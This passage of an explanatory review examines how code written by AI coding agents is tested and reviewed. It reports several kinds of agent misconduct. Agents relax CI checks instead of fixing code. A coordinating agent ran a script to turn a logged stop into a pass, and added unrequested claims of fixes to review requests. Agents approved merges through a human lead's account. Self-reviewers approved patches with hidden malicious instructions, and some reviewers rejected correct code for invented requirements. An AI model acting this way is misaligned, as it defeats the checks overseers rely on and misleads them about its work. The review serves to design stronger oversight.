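Many of the Java pull requests could not gain coverage because existing tests already ran every changed line. That was rare in Python. About three quarters of the Python pull requests without a gain contained new tests, but those tests did not run the changed lines. The agents did best on new Java features, where their tests raised coverage from 39.7% to 87.0%, although this result is based on only 17 pull requests.

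Error-handling code had the least coverage. Tests missed 81% of the changed lines in error-handling blocks in Python code and 86% in Java code, though there were only 43 such lines in Java. This code runs when, for example, a payment fails or a file is missing, so a fault in it can stay hidden until something else goes wrong.

Dipongkor and colleagues had no comparison group of human pull requests, so they can't tell whether people would have tested the same changes better. But they found that test suites often pass without testing the lines an agent has just written. A team can check for this automatically on each pull request.

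### How strict the tests are

A test that runs a line may still check very little. An assertion is the part of a test that compares a result with what was expected. It is strong if it requires a particular value, such as a total of $300, and weak if it requires only that some total exists. Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, used a program to classify the assertions in Python files from the AIDev collection. The program rated as strong 88.1% of the assertions written by people and 85.4% of those in a random sample of agents' files.

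Agents also tried more kinds of unusual input. Zero appeared as an input in 27.7% of their files, compared with 11.2% of people's, and empty lists and missing values were also more common. But their files contained more patterns that can make a test pass on one run and fail on the next, such as random values.

These results suggest that agents' tests aren't much weaker than people's, but the evidence is thin. Jhanglani and colleagues acknowledge that their program couldn't parse the assertion style of pytest, a popular Python testing tool, and that this invalidates a direct comparison. The program recognised assertions in 1,730 of the 24,941 human files and in 4,046 of an equal number of agent files. Agents' apparent lead in testing unusual inputs may therefore partly reflect how many files in each group contained tests.

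Even a perfect measurement of test strength wouldn't show whether the tests are correct. The shop agent's test checks exactly which report an order belongs in, and it covers a boundary case. It would score well on strength and coverage even though it enforces the wrong month end.

### When an agent's own tests count as evidence

Results from both benchmarks indicate that a passing run of tests the agent chose and interpreted itself should barely change anyone's confidence in the code. An independent check could change it much more. If such a check had caught half of the wrong submissions in BOBA-Bench and accepted all the correct ones, only 4.5% of the submissions it accepted would have been wrong (4.3 ÷ 95.7).

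An agent's test deserves more weight when somebody can confirm that it runs the changed lines, which a coverage report will show, and that it fails on the old code and passes on the new code. A test that passes on both doesn't show that the change did anything. If a test passed before the change and fails after it, that is evidence of a regression, whatever explanation the agent offers. The project's existing tests should also still pass without the agent having edited them.

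None of this rules out a misreading shared by the code and its tests, so the source of the expected result also matters. When an agent reorganises code without meaning to change its behaviour, it can take the expected results from the old program, and its own tests are then good evidence for the cases they cover. The same is true if the agent faithfully copies worked examples from the request. If the shop's accountant says that an order placed at 9 p.m. in New York on 31 January belongs in the January report, the agent can write that test, and its code will fail until it uses the right time zone. If the agent also chooses the expected result, the test records its assumption, and a person who knows when the month ends still has to read it.

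## Whether a second agent can tell correct code from wrong code

An agent that misreads a request can repeat the misreading in its tests, so many teams also have a second agent review the code. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the platform. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. A second agent is useful only if it finds faults that the first agent's tests missed.

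### How often two checks miss the same fault

Suppose two checks each miss 30% of wrong changes. If their misses are unrelated, a wrong change gets past both 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). For checks with miss rates m₁ and m₂, the general formula is:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here r is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the two checks miss exactly the same changes. The square root is the product of the two standard deviations, so the second term measures how much the misses overlap beyond chance. If each check misses 30% of wrong changes and r is 0.5, a wrong change gets past both checks 19.5% of the time. The second check then misses 65% of the wrong changes that the first one missed (19.5 ÷ 30), although it misses only 30% of wrong changes overall.

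Two reviewers can have correlated misses without being alike. Suppose 20 of 100 wrong changes are wrong because of something the task description leaves out, such as the time zone in which a shop's month ends. No reviewer with only that description can catch those 20. If each reviewer also misses 10 of the other 80 at random, each misses 30, and two reviewers will both miss about 21, a correlation of about 0.58. A third reviewer with the same description would barely help, because it would miss those 20 too.

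People who work separately also make the same mistakes. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification, then ran each one on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent.

Language models show a similar pattern when they write code. In BOBA-Bench, Cuadron and Gupta found that all ten models failed 16% of the 280 chains of requests on the first attempt, and all ten passed another 16%. If the failures were unrelated, one would expect fewer than one such chain. Some requests are harder for every model, and the changes most likely to be wrong are often also the hardest for a reviewer to judge.

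### One model reviewing another's draft

Using a different model as the reviewer is the obvious way to reduce this overlap. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), using 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, each wrote a solution to every problem, then reviewed both sets of drafts. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run any code. It had to return either the unchanged draft or a corrected version, and hidden tests checked whether the returned program was correct.

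| Writer | Reviewer | Correct | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | | | $0.19 | 39 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 | 112 s |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 | 68 s |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | | | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 | 136 s |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 | 118 s |

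Claude's review made GPT-5.5's drafts much better, but GPT-5.5's review made Claude's worse. GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Claude's 10 failing programs but broke 13 of the 106 that worked. In one case, it replaced a working method for calculating running medians with one that failed the tests.

These results suggest that a reviewer's ability matters more than whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the code. GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's failures than Claude did itself. Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's drafts and GPT-5.5 fixed 21, but Claude was also the better programmer. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of ability from the effect of using a different model. They cite earlier work by Olausson and colleagues, in which repair helped most when a stronger model corrected a weaker model's code.

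A team with access to both models would have done best to have Claude write the code without a review. Claude alone solved slightly more problems than the best pairing, at about half the cost. If the team had to use GPT-5.5 to write the code, each additional correct program would have cost about $1.40 with Claude reviewing and $0.95 with GPT-5.5 reviewing its own code.

In at least one of the fixes, Claude left the logic alone and only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading the answer. The instructions also made it easy for the reviewer to make a draft worse, because it had to return a whole program and had no separate step for deciding whether the draft needed changing. Contest problems also state their requirements completely, so results on them can't show how a reviewer handles a task like the shop's, where the description leaves out something important.

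### A model reviewing its own code

The simplest choice of second reviewer is the model that wrote the code. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model's ratings of its own code depend on where the review takes place. They had models write patches for SWE-bench problems and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. In some trials, the model rated its patch in the same response or in its next turn. In others, the researchers started a new conversation and presented the patch in the user's message. They used SWE-bench's tests to determine which patches worked.

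When GPT-5 rated patches in a new conversation, it rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated a patch from its previous turn, and to 89% when it rated the patch in the same response that produced it. GPT-5 was more lenient in these two cases, mostly toward failing patches. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in formats that made them look like Sonnet's own work, the figure stayed at 99%, so the bias appeared only when the model had actually written the code.

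The researchers also tested patches in which the model had obeyed malicious instructions hidden in the code. In one setting, a model became five times as likely to approve such a patch when it rated its own work in the same conversation. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code barely changed its ratings. Teams can therefore avoid this bias by starting a new conversation for the review, which uses few tokens beyond those needed to read the code again.

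However, a new conversation doesn't make a model neutral about its own work. In BOBA-Bench, every review took place in a new conversation that didn't identify the author. Claude Opus 5.5 still accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations, compared with 75% of other models', and the gap was about twice as large for the three GPT models.

One possible explanation is that models recognise their own code. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, found little sign of this when they showed five models single solutions and asked each model whether it had written them. After adjusting for how readily each model claimed authorship, they found accuracy between 49% and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the models had to pick their own solution from a pair, most tended to choose the longer one.

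Barkhordar and Thapa found one clear case of a model preferring its own code. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged its own solutions better than DeepSeek-V3's 75% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging the same pairs, chose Haiku's 63% of the time. The difference disappeared after the researchers removed comments and type hints and gave the variables neutral names. Haiku seems to have rated well-documented code higher, whichever model wrote it. A team could remove such cues before a review, but this would also remove comments that explain what the code is for.

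The solutions in that experiment averaged between 7 and 20 lines, and most of the models were small or fast versions, so stronger models may recognise their own work better. But a model could also favour its own code without recognising it. If a specification is vague, the model may interpret it the same way when writing the code and when reviewing it. The code then looks right to the reviewer, whether or not it passes the hidden tests. This would also explain why the GPT models rejected fewer of their own correct implementations. If so, using a new conversation and neutral variable names will remove some of the bias but won't stop the model from repeating its misreading of the specification.

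### Reviewers that reject correct code

A reviewer can also fail by finding faults that don't exist. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 small programming tasks, each with one correct and one buggy solution. The models had to judge from the code alone whether each solution met the requirement. Some prompts called for only a yes or no, some also called for an explanation, and some called for an explanation and a fix.

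The longer instructions made GPT-4o much stricter but worse at telling correct code from buggy code. In one collection of tasks, it rejected 26% of the correct solutions when it only had to answer yes or no, 59% when it also had to explain, and 73% when it also had to propose a fix. It accepted 2% of the buggy solutions with the yes-or-no question and none with the longer instructions. The difference between the shares of buggy and correct code it rejected therefore shrank from 71 percentage points to 27.

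Other models reacted less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26% of the same correct solutions with the simplest question and 36% with the longest, while Gemini 2.0 Flash became slightly more lenient when asked for an explanation. These models are old, and the effect may differ in size for current ones. False rejections are still a problem, though, since the GPT models in BOBA-Bench rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code they reviewed.

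Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In 48%, the reason given was faulty logic, often with no example of an input on which the code would fail. In another 14%, the reason was that the code didn't meet a requirement that nobody had stated. A developer who receives such a comment has to check whether the problem is real, which can take longer than the agent took to write the comment.

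One remedy is to require evidence for each rejection. Jin and Chen propose running tests on both the original code and the reviewer's corrected version. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes Arbiter, an agent that supports a rejection with an input on which the program fails. In one case, Arbiter found a flaw in a solution that had earned full marks on the official USA Computing Olympiad tests. The program used a particular number as a special marker, although that number could also occur as a real value. Arbiter wrote a generator for an input that would cause this clash, and the contest server confirmed that the program gave the wrong answer.

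With this kind of proof, nobody has to trust the agent's opinion. It works well in contests because the server can check that the input is allowed and already has the right answer. For the shop's sales report, an agent could easily produce an order placed at 9 p.m. New York time on 31 January, but someone would still have to say which month it belongs to. If an agent doesn't find a breaking input, the code may still be wrong.

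### What the error rates mean for 1,000 changes

How much a reviewer helps depends on how often it accepts wrong code, how often it rejects correct code, and how much of the code is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer in BOBA-Bench, accepted 77% of wrong code and rejected 7.8% of correct code. GPT-6 Astra was much stricter, accepting 40.4% of wrong code and rejecting 58.4% of correct code. Suppose each reviews 1,000 changes, of which 160 are wrong, which is about the share of requests that Opus 5.5 itself left incomplete in the benchmark's chains.

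| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes rejected | 37 | 95 |
| Wrong changes accepted | 123 | 65 |
| Correct changes rejected | 66 | 491 |
| Correct changes accepted | 774 | 349 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 36% | 16% |
| Share of accepted changes that are wrong | 13.7% | 15.6% |

Before review, 16% of the changes are wrong. Of the changes Opus 5.5 accepts, 13.7% are still wrong, and nearly two thirds of the changes it rejects are correct. GPT-6 Astra catches more than twice as many wrong changes, but only because it rejects most of the changes it reviews. Rejecting 59% of the changes at random would give almost the same result.

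Using both reviewers doesn't solve the problem, even if their mistakes are unrelated. If a change needed approval from both, about 50 wrong changes and 322 correct ones would get through, so 13.4% of the accepted changes would be wrong. That is hardly better than Opus 5.5 alone, and the team would block 62% of its correct work. Independence isn't enough, because a check must also reject wrong changes more often than correct ones. Rejecting changes at random, for example, is independent of every other check but useless. Opus 5.5 rejected wrong code 15 percentage points more often than correct code, while for GPT-6 Astra the difference was about one point.

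A more capable reviewer would make a large difference. If it missed 30% of wrong changes and rejected 5% of correct ones, it would catch 112 of the 160 wrong changes and raise 42 false alarms. Only 5.7% of the changes it accepted would be wrong.

Reviewers did better in the other experiments. Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 wrong drafts in Xiang and colleagues' study, and GPT-5 ranked its own patches almost perfectly in Khullar and colleagues'. These studies used different models and tasks from BOBA-Bench, and their code had also been tested less before review. The writer in each submitted a single attempt without testing it, whereas the agents in BOBA-Bench had normally tested their code first.

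The reviewers in BOBA-Bench ran their own tests on the code in 94% to 98% of reviews, but their error rates in those reviews were within two percentage points of their overall rates. A second agent may therefore help most with a rough draft, and its approval adds little once the writer has tested the code and declared it done.

### Reviewing agents in real projects

Researchers studying real projects rarely know which changes were wrong, so they look at what happened to the pull requests. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests from the AIDev collection that had review comments. They focused on the 2,456 with no formal verdict, because reviewing agents working alone never gave one.

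| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents only | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| People only | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
| Both | 999 | 63.3% | 18.6% | 18.1% |

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that reviewing agents should assist people, not replace them. These figures don't establish that, though it may be good advice, and the researchers caution that a correlation doesn't prove a cause. Maintainers are more likely to comment on changes they want, while a change that interests nobody may receive only an automatic comment before someone closes it. A low merge rate would also be expected if the agents were good at finding faults. A merge doesn't prove that the code was good, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which acceptance was a poor guide to the quality of the code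 afterwards.

Chowdhury and colleagues attribute part of the difference to trivial comments. They used keywords and manual checks to pick out comments about serious matters such as crashes, security and performance. In 59 of the 98 pull requests that had only agents' comments and were closed without merging, these serious comments made up 30% or less of the total. But they didn't analyse the merged pull requests this way, and those may have contained just as many trivial comments.

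Other evidence suggests that developers find much of this feedback unhelpful. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied 31,073 reviews by CodeRabbit's agent and developers' responses to them. Developers accepted 36.4% and discussed another 7.3%. The acceptance rate doesn't measure accuracy, though, because a developer in a hurry may dismiss a correct warning or accept a harmless suggestion to close the discussion. *CR-Bench*, a benchmark for reviewing agents, also found in a preliminary study that agents can produce a lot of noise for each useful comment.

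The largest study is Zhong, Noei and colleagues' *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. It divides each project's history into three periods, the first before the project used generative AI for review, the second with language models that only wrote comments, and the third with reviewing agents that could also look up project files and run tools. In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually or moved quickly to agents, reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents led to faster decisions than reviews by people alone. Review quality did not improve, and most combinations of people and AI showed more signs of a poor review process than people alone.

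Zhong and colleagues looked for six of those signs, none of which is a fault in the code. They include a wait of more than two days, a change of more than 500 lines, a description without enough context, and the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. A project that has one agent review everything will always show this last sign, however good the agent is.

The result on speed has a similar weakness, because some of the apparent gain may come from the size of the changes. Zhong and colleagues divided the time to a decision by the size of the change, and in these projects agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes. A two-day wait works out to ten days per thousand lines for a 200-line change, but only two days per thousand for a 1,000-line change.

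Meta's incident figures don't settle the matter either, because RADAR's other filters remove the riskier changes before its reviewing agent sees them.

### Why the laboratory and field results differ

The laboratory results range from excellent to little better than guessing, while the field studies mostly show faster decisions and many ignored comments. These findings don't conflict, because they measure different things. Laboratory researchers use hidden tests to establish which code is wrong, so they can calculate how often a reviewer accepts wrong code and how often it rejects correct code. Researchers in the field can see how developers behaved, but usually not whether the reviewer was right.

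Code that passes hidden tests may still be unfit to merge. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows this for a widely used benchmark, and mentions poor code quality and disregard for a project's standards among the problems. If a study defines correct code as code that passes hidden tests, it counts a reviewing agent's rejection of such a change as a mistake, even though a maintainer might agree with the agent.

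In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, the reviewer's output was final, so a needless rewrite could turn a success into a failure. On GitHub, an agent usually leaves a comment instead, which a developer can follow, dispute or ignore. If developers have learned to skip these comments, even good ones have no effect. A bad comment may only waste time if somebody checks it.

GitHub's *ReviewBench* is an open benchmark for reviewing agents. It is built on what the company calls representative pull requests and uses more than one source of evidence to establish which problems are real. It should give a better idea of how agents handle everyday changes than contest problems do. A company would still have to test a reviewing agent on its own product to learn whether the agent reduces the number of faults there.

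### A trial on a company's own changes

A company could begin by having several reviewing agents judge every agent-written change as soon as the coding agent submits it. For a few months, nobody would see the verdicts, and people would review changes as usual. One reviewer would be the model that wrote the change, in the same conversation. The second would be the same model in a new conversation, and the third a model of similar ability from a different developer. Matching their abilities would avoid the problem in Xiang and colleagues' study, where the more independent reviewer of GPT-5.5's code was also the stronger one.

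The company would then have to find out which changes were wrong. It could use faults that people found in review, as well as later bug fixes, reverts and incidents. Later corrections are worth following. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites work by Rahman and Shihab in which developers changed agents' code less often than people's, but most of the changes they did make were corrections. Some faults stay hidden longer than any trial lasts, so experienced engineers would also need to examine every change that at least one agent rejected and a random sample of those that all the agents accepted.

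This would give both error rates for each reviewer at the company's actual share of wrong changes. It would also show how often two reviewers missed the same fault, which none of the studies of reviewing agents has measured on everyday work. With about 300 known wrong changes, the company could estimate the correlation r to within roughly 0.1. If 16% of its changes were wrong, finding that many would take about 1,900 changes, or somewhat more because the engineers would examine only a sample of the accepted ones.

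The silent trial would show whether the agents can judge code, but not whether using them improves the code. To test that, the company could assign changes at random to two groups. In one, a rejection by the best reviewer would block the merge until someone had answered it, and in the other the verdict would stay hidden. The company would then compare the two groups by the faults that surfaced later and the hours developers spent answering false alarms.

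The correlation would also help the company decide what to improve next. If a model from another developer catches most of what the first reviewer misses, a second review is probably worth paying for. If both miss the same faults, the engineers should look at what those faults have in common. If the agents missed them because they lacked a fact, such as when the shop's month ends, adding that fact to the task description will help more than adding another reviewer.

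## What has to be built

Reviewing agents can share blind spots, so a replacement for the colleague and the inherited test suite has to combine checks that draw on different sources. It needs a statement of intended behaviour written before the code, tests the coding agent can't influence, a reviewer that doesn't start from the author's assumptions, a merge permission the agent doesn't hold, a person accountable for the result, and a record of lessons for later tasks. All of these exist in some form, but researchers have mostly tested them one at a time.

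Suppose the online shop wants customers who forget their password to receive an email with a link that lets them choose a new one.

### Deciding the behaviour before the code exists

A junior engineer finds out what the team wants by asking. An agent needs much of that in writing, and the other checks need something to compare the code with. For the password reset, the statement might say:

- A link works only once.
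- A link stops working 30 minutes after the shop sends it.
- The old password stops working as soon as the customer chooses a new one.

A test can refute each of these, but it can't refute "the reset must be secure." Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, call such a document a verification contract. It lists what must be demonstrated before release and what evidence will count, and a person approves it before any code is written. Undecided points stay in it as open questions so the agent doesn't decide them without telling anyone.

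Tools for working this way already exist. In GitHub's Spec Kit, the coding agent drafts the specification and the developer reviews it, according to *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects. One student told the agent "you can write the spec." A specification written like that contains the agent's guesses, and tests based on it will repeat them. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) offers 40 practices for finding gaps in a specification before the agent fills them with guesses.

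There is little independent evidence that written specifications lead to better code. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues note in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) that most of the evidence comes from companies that make the tools. Their study of 21 practitioners and 266 repositories suggests that implementation detail makes specifications go out of date. Practitioners also said they compared code with the specification mainly when they finished a change, not later.

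Agents can help find gaps in a specification. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, analysed nine features from seven of their own projects. A reviewing agent checked each planning document before they approved it, and its first review of every specification reported at least one defect serious enough to block the next stage. The most common were unsupported technical claims and subjective tests of success. Nobody established how many of the reported defects were real. In Sion and April's experiments, an agent that read the specification before seeing any code raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. But for a service that stored private documents, no agent asked whether an administrator could read all of them.

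### Tests that the author can't reach

The junior's colleagues had chosen the expected results in the old test suite. For a new feature, someone other than the coding agent has to derive tests from the approved statement and keep the agent from accessing them, as StrongDM partly does with its scenarios. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes how to enforce this by keeping hidden tests in storage that the coding agent's environment never connects to, making visible tests read-only, and running the hidden tests afterwards in a separate environment. The test writer also shouldn't copy the coding agent's code. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) prevents this by replacing the relevant code with placeholders while an agent writes the tests.

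Sion and April measured how much such tests add. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services five times each and wrote its own tests. Other agents then wrote tests for the same services in new conversations. The researchers ran every set of tests against 46 versions of the services, each with one planted fault.

| Source of the tests | Planted faults detected | Extra tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
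| The coding agent itself | 85.1% | none |
| Same model, new conversation, specification only | 90.6% | 67,000 |
| Same model, new conversation, specification and code | 93.7% | 76,000 |
| Same model, new conversation, specification first and code later | 95.4% | 126,000 |
| GPT-5.5, specification first and code later | 85.1% | 70,000 |

The gain came from 11 of the 46 faults, on which the best independent tests did better than the coding agent's. They did worse on one fault and equally well on the rest. Typically, the coding agent had implemented a subtle rule correctly but hadn't tested it, so its tests wouldn't fail if a later change broke the rule. This is good evidence that independent tests protect against regressions, but weaker evidence that they catch an agent's own mistakes, because all 15 finished programs were correct. Using GPT-5.5 added nothing, but comparing one pair of models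 can't separate the effect of a model's developer from the effect of its ability.

Independent tests can also be wrong. Between 0.7% and 2.3% of them failed on correct code, mostly because they required something the specification left open. One bad test can block a change, and the most thorough set of tests would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, even after the researchers allowed for a fault in their test runner. The coding agent therefore needs a way to dispute a test, and a person has to settle the dispute.

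When a test fails, Sion and April give the coding agent the input that broke the program and the guarantee it violated, but not the test itself. The agent can then repair the fault without learning what else the tests cover. In BOBA-Bench, agents repaired some of their mistakes even when told only that an outside check had failed.

### A reviewer that starts afresh and tries the software

Tests can't cover requirements that nobody thought to state, so a reviewer still has to consider the whole change, as the junior's senior colleague did. The cheapest substitute is a reviewing agent in a new conversation. For *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A review in a new conversation found 27% of them. A second review in the original conversation found 23% and raised more false alarms, but a single review there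 found 28%. Song first reported that the new conversation had a clear advantage over the single review, but withdrew the claim after finding that the records of one run couldn't be verified. A better reason to use a new conversation is Khullar and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 judged its own patches more accurately in one.

Newer models find many real bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 open-source pull requests containing bugs that people had since confirmed. They asked agents to review each one without telling them it had a bug. Claude Opus 5 named the bug among its top five comments 71.9% of the time, at about $3 and ten minutes per review. The best-known result from five months earlier in their comparison was 47.7%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

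This looks far better than the near-guessing in BOBA-Bench, but the task was easier in that the agents didn't have to accept or reject anything and weren't penalized for wrong comments, although Opus 5 made about six comments per review. Detection also fell by up to 25.5% on two large private codebases, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which uses different bugs and agents, reports that even the strongest agent found only about a third of the bugs.

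Most reviewing agents rarely use their ability to run software. In Yang and colleagues' study, the agents ran code in 8% of their steps. They opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in 56.2%. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because it was described as working correctly in both a code comment and the pull request's description.

A team can reduce this risk by giving the reviewer the approved statement of behaviour, instructions to try the software and, as OpenAI's team does, a running copy of it. The reviewer's instructions should leave out the author's account of the work, but this is easy to get wrong. In 39 of the 81 review requests that Abdo and Brom could examine, the agent coordinating the work had added text of its own, such as claims that it had fixed earlier problems.

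### A merge permission outside the agent's control

These checks work only if the coding agent can't merge its change without passing them. Human teams normally hold junior developers to this with a platform rule. A written instruction to the agent is a poor substitute, as Abdo and Brom's logs show. After each batch of tasks, the coordinating agent was instructed to compare the files with an earlier list and stop if it found a change that no task had declared. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks, but the check stopped work in only four of those cases. Many of the changes were harmless temporary files. In one case, the agent logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass, but the script edited the wrong line and left the original verdict in place.

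GitHub and similar platforms can enforce the rule by refusing a merge until the tests pass and another account approves. But an agent may be using that account. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a financial software startup with three engineers, where agents worked through people's accounts. From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding automatic dependency updates, had a passing check and an approval from an account other than the author's. In 71 of them, the only approval came from an agent using the account of Manji, the technical lead. Manji had made some of these decisions personally and left others to agents, and nobody had recorded which.

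The rule therefore has to cover credentials as well as approvals. Coding agents should have their own accounts, without the right to merge or to change the merge rules. Manji also recommends recording who made a decision separately from which account submitted it. A script can later check whether every merge had a valid approval and a passing check on the exact version merged. Manji's script made about a thousand requests to GitHub to check 786 pull requests and found merges that had bypassed the rule.

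### A person who answers for the change

The platform can show that the checks passed, but someone still has to decide whether passing them is enough. In Sion and April's design, that person receives a report that labels each requirement as verified, partly verified, violated or not verified, and lists what the tests couldn't cover. They haven't yet tested whether these reports lead to better decisions. Yang and colleagues would let agents work unsupervised only on narrow, low-consequence changes, and would have an accountable person make the final decision on all other changes.

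GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* (2026) suggests a ten-minute review. The reviewer first judges how complex the change is, then looks for anything that weakens the continuous integration checks. An agent whose work fails these checks may relax them instead of fixing the code, so the reviewer blocks the merge unless someone explicitly justifies the weakening. The reviewer then searches for new functions that duplicate existing ones and follows the most important path through the change from input to output, including its limits and permission checks. A change to the program's logic also needs a test that fails on the old code.

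GitHub advises running an automated review as a prerequisite for human review, not a replacement. If a pull request is large and has no clear plan, the reviewer should ask for smaller parts before commenting. It also helps if whoever started the agent has already checked the change. Newman and colleagues' respondents put this strategy in their top two more often than any other.

GitHub offers no evidence on how many faults this checklist catches. At McIntosh and colleagues' limit of 200 lines an hour, ten minutes is enough for about 33 lines. If a change is longer, the reviewer reads only part of the code, so a team that sorts changes by risk should allow more time for the high-risk ones.

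### Lessons that reach the next task

Lessons from review reach an agent's next task only through written notes. In Abdo and Brom's study, the agent proposed eight lessons at the end of one feature, and the researchers approved three. The planning documents for the next feature cited those three. In another project, a warning about a file-synchronisation program reached the next feature on the same day. These cases show that agents can find and use such notes, but not that they then make fewer mistakes.

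Someone has to delete old notes as well as add new ones, because outdated notes can do harm. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment in which two coding agents followed an outdated instruction file over the existing code in 90.1% of choices where nobody had corrected them. Notes also help only if someone acts on them. In one of Abdo and Brom's projects, an agent reported the same problem with two figures in four separate tasks, but the problem remained until the authors found it themselves.

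Yang and colleagues still treat memory built from past reviews and incidents as a research goal. In the meantime, a team can turn the most important lessons into tests or automatic rules, which apply even if the agent doesn't read the notes.

### Checking the checkers

A team that relies on tests needs to know whether they would notice a fault. Mutation testing measures this by planting small faults in a program, one at a time, and counting the share that the tests detect. Suppose the shop's code decides whether a reset link is valid like this:

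```python
def link_is_valid(age_in_minutes, used):
    return age_in_minutes <= 30 and not used
```

Three tests check that the function accepts an unused link after 5 minutes, rejects an unused link after 60 minutes, and rejects a used link after 5 minutes. All three pass, and they run every line. A tool now makes four faulty versions:

| Planted fault | Do the three tests detect it? |
|---|---|
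| `and` becomes `or` | Yes |
| The code omits `not` | Yes |
| `<=` becomes `<` | No |
| `30` becomes `31` | No |

The tests detect two of the four mutants, so their mutation score is 50%, although their coverage is 100%. Adding one test at exactly 30 minutes and another at 31 raises the score to 100%.

Free tools such as mutmut and cosmic-ray plant the faults automatically. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends the method especially when one agent writes both the code and its tests. It adds that a score below 100% isn't always a problem, because some planted faults don't change what the program does and no test could detect them.

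Agents can use the results to improve their tests. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) had a model write tests for four Python modules, then gave it a list of the planted faults those tests had missed. In up to four more rounds, the model wrote tests that caught an average of 78% of the missed faults.

The resulting tests are stricter but not necessarily right, because Otterson's procedure keeps only tests that the original code passes. If that code mistakenly let links work for 300 minutes, the new tests would enforce a limit of exactly 300. Tests with a high score can also miss faults. In Sion and April's study, the coding agent's tests detected about 95% of the small, automatically generated faults but only 85% of the planted faults described earlier, many of which involved interactions between several rules.

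Even the test setup can distort results. Otterson at first found an overwhelming difference between two companies' models, but nearly all of it came from an output limit that had cut off one model's longer answers.

A team can test a reviewing agent with the same mix of correct and deliberately faulty changes that could test human reviewers, and measure how many faulty changes the agent accepts and how many correct ones it rejects. The deliberate faults can be realistic. In blind comparisons for *WitnessGym* (2026), a benchmark that plants bugs in real projects, judges found it difficult to tell the planted bugs from historical ones. Yang and colleagues suggest building the test from a project's own past bugs instead. The team can quickly rerun either test whenever it changes models.

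### Agents that audit other people's tests

Agents can also find gaps in tests that experts wrote. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied AtCoder, a programming-contest site that accepts a program if it passes the organisers' hidden tests. For each of 106 problems, they gave a coding agent the description and one correct solution, and asked it for inputs that might make a faulty program fail. The agent did not see the official tests or the programs being checked.

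The researchers then ran these inputs on 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted. Inputs from OpenAI's Codex exposed 589 (2.9%) of the programs as faulty. Inputs from five agents together exposed 906.

To confirm that the programs were at fault and not the new tests, Xie and colleagues took the expected answers from eight accepted solutions to each problem. A separate checker, written from the problem description alone, confirmed that each input was allowed. They also withdrew 125 of Codex's 729 repeatable findings because a larger group of accepted solutions agreed with the suspect program. Another 15 were harmless rounding differences. People examined a sample of 203 findings across the five agents and overturned none.

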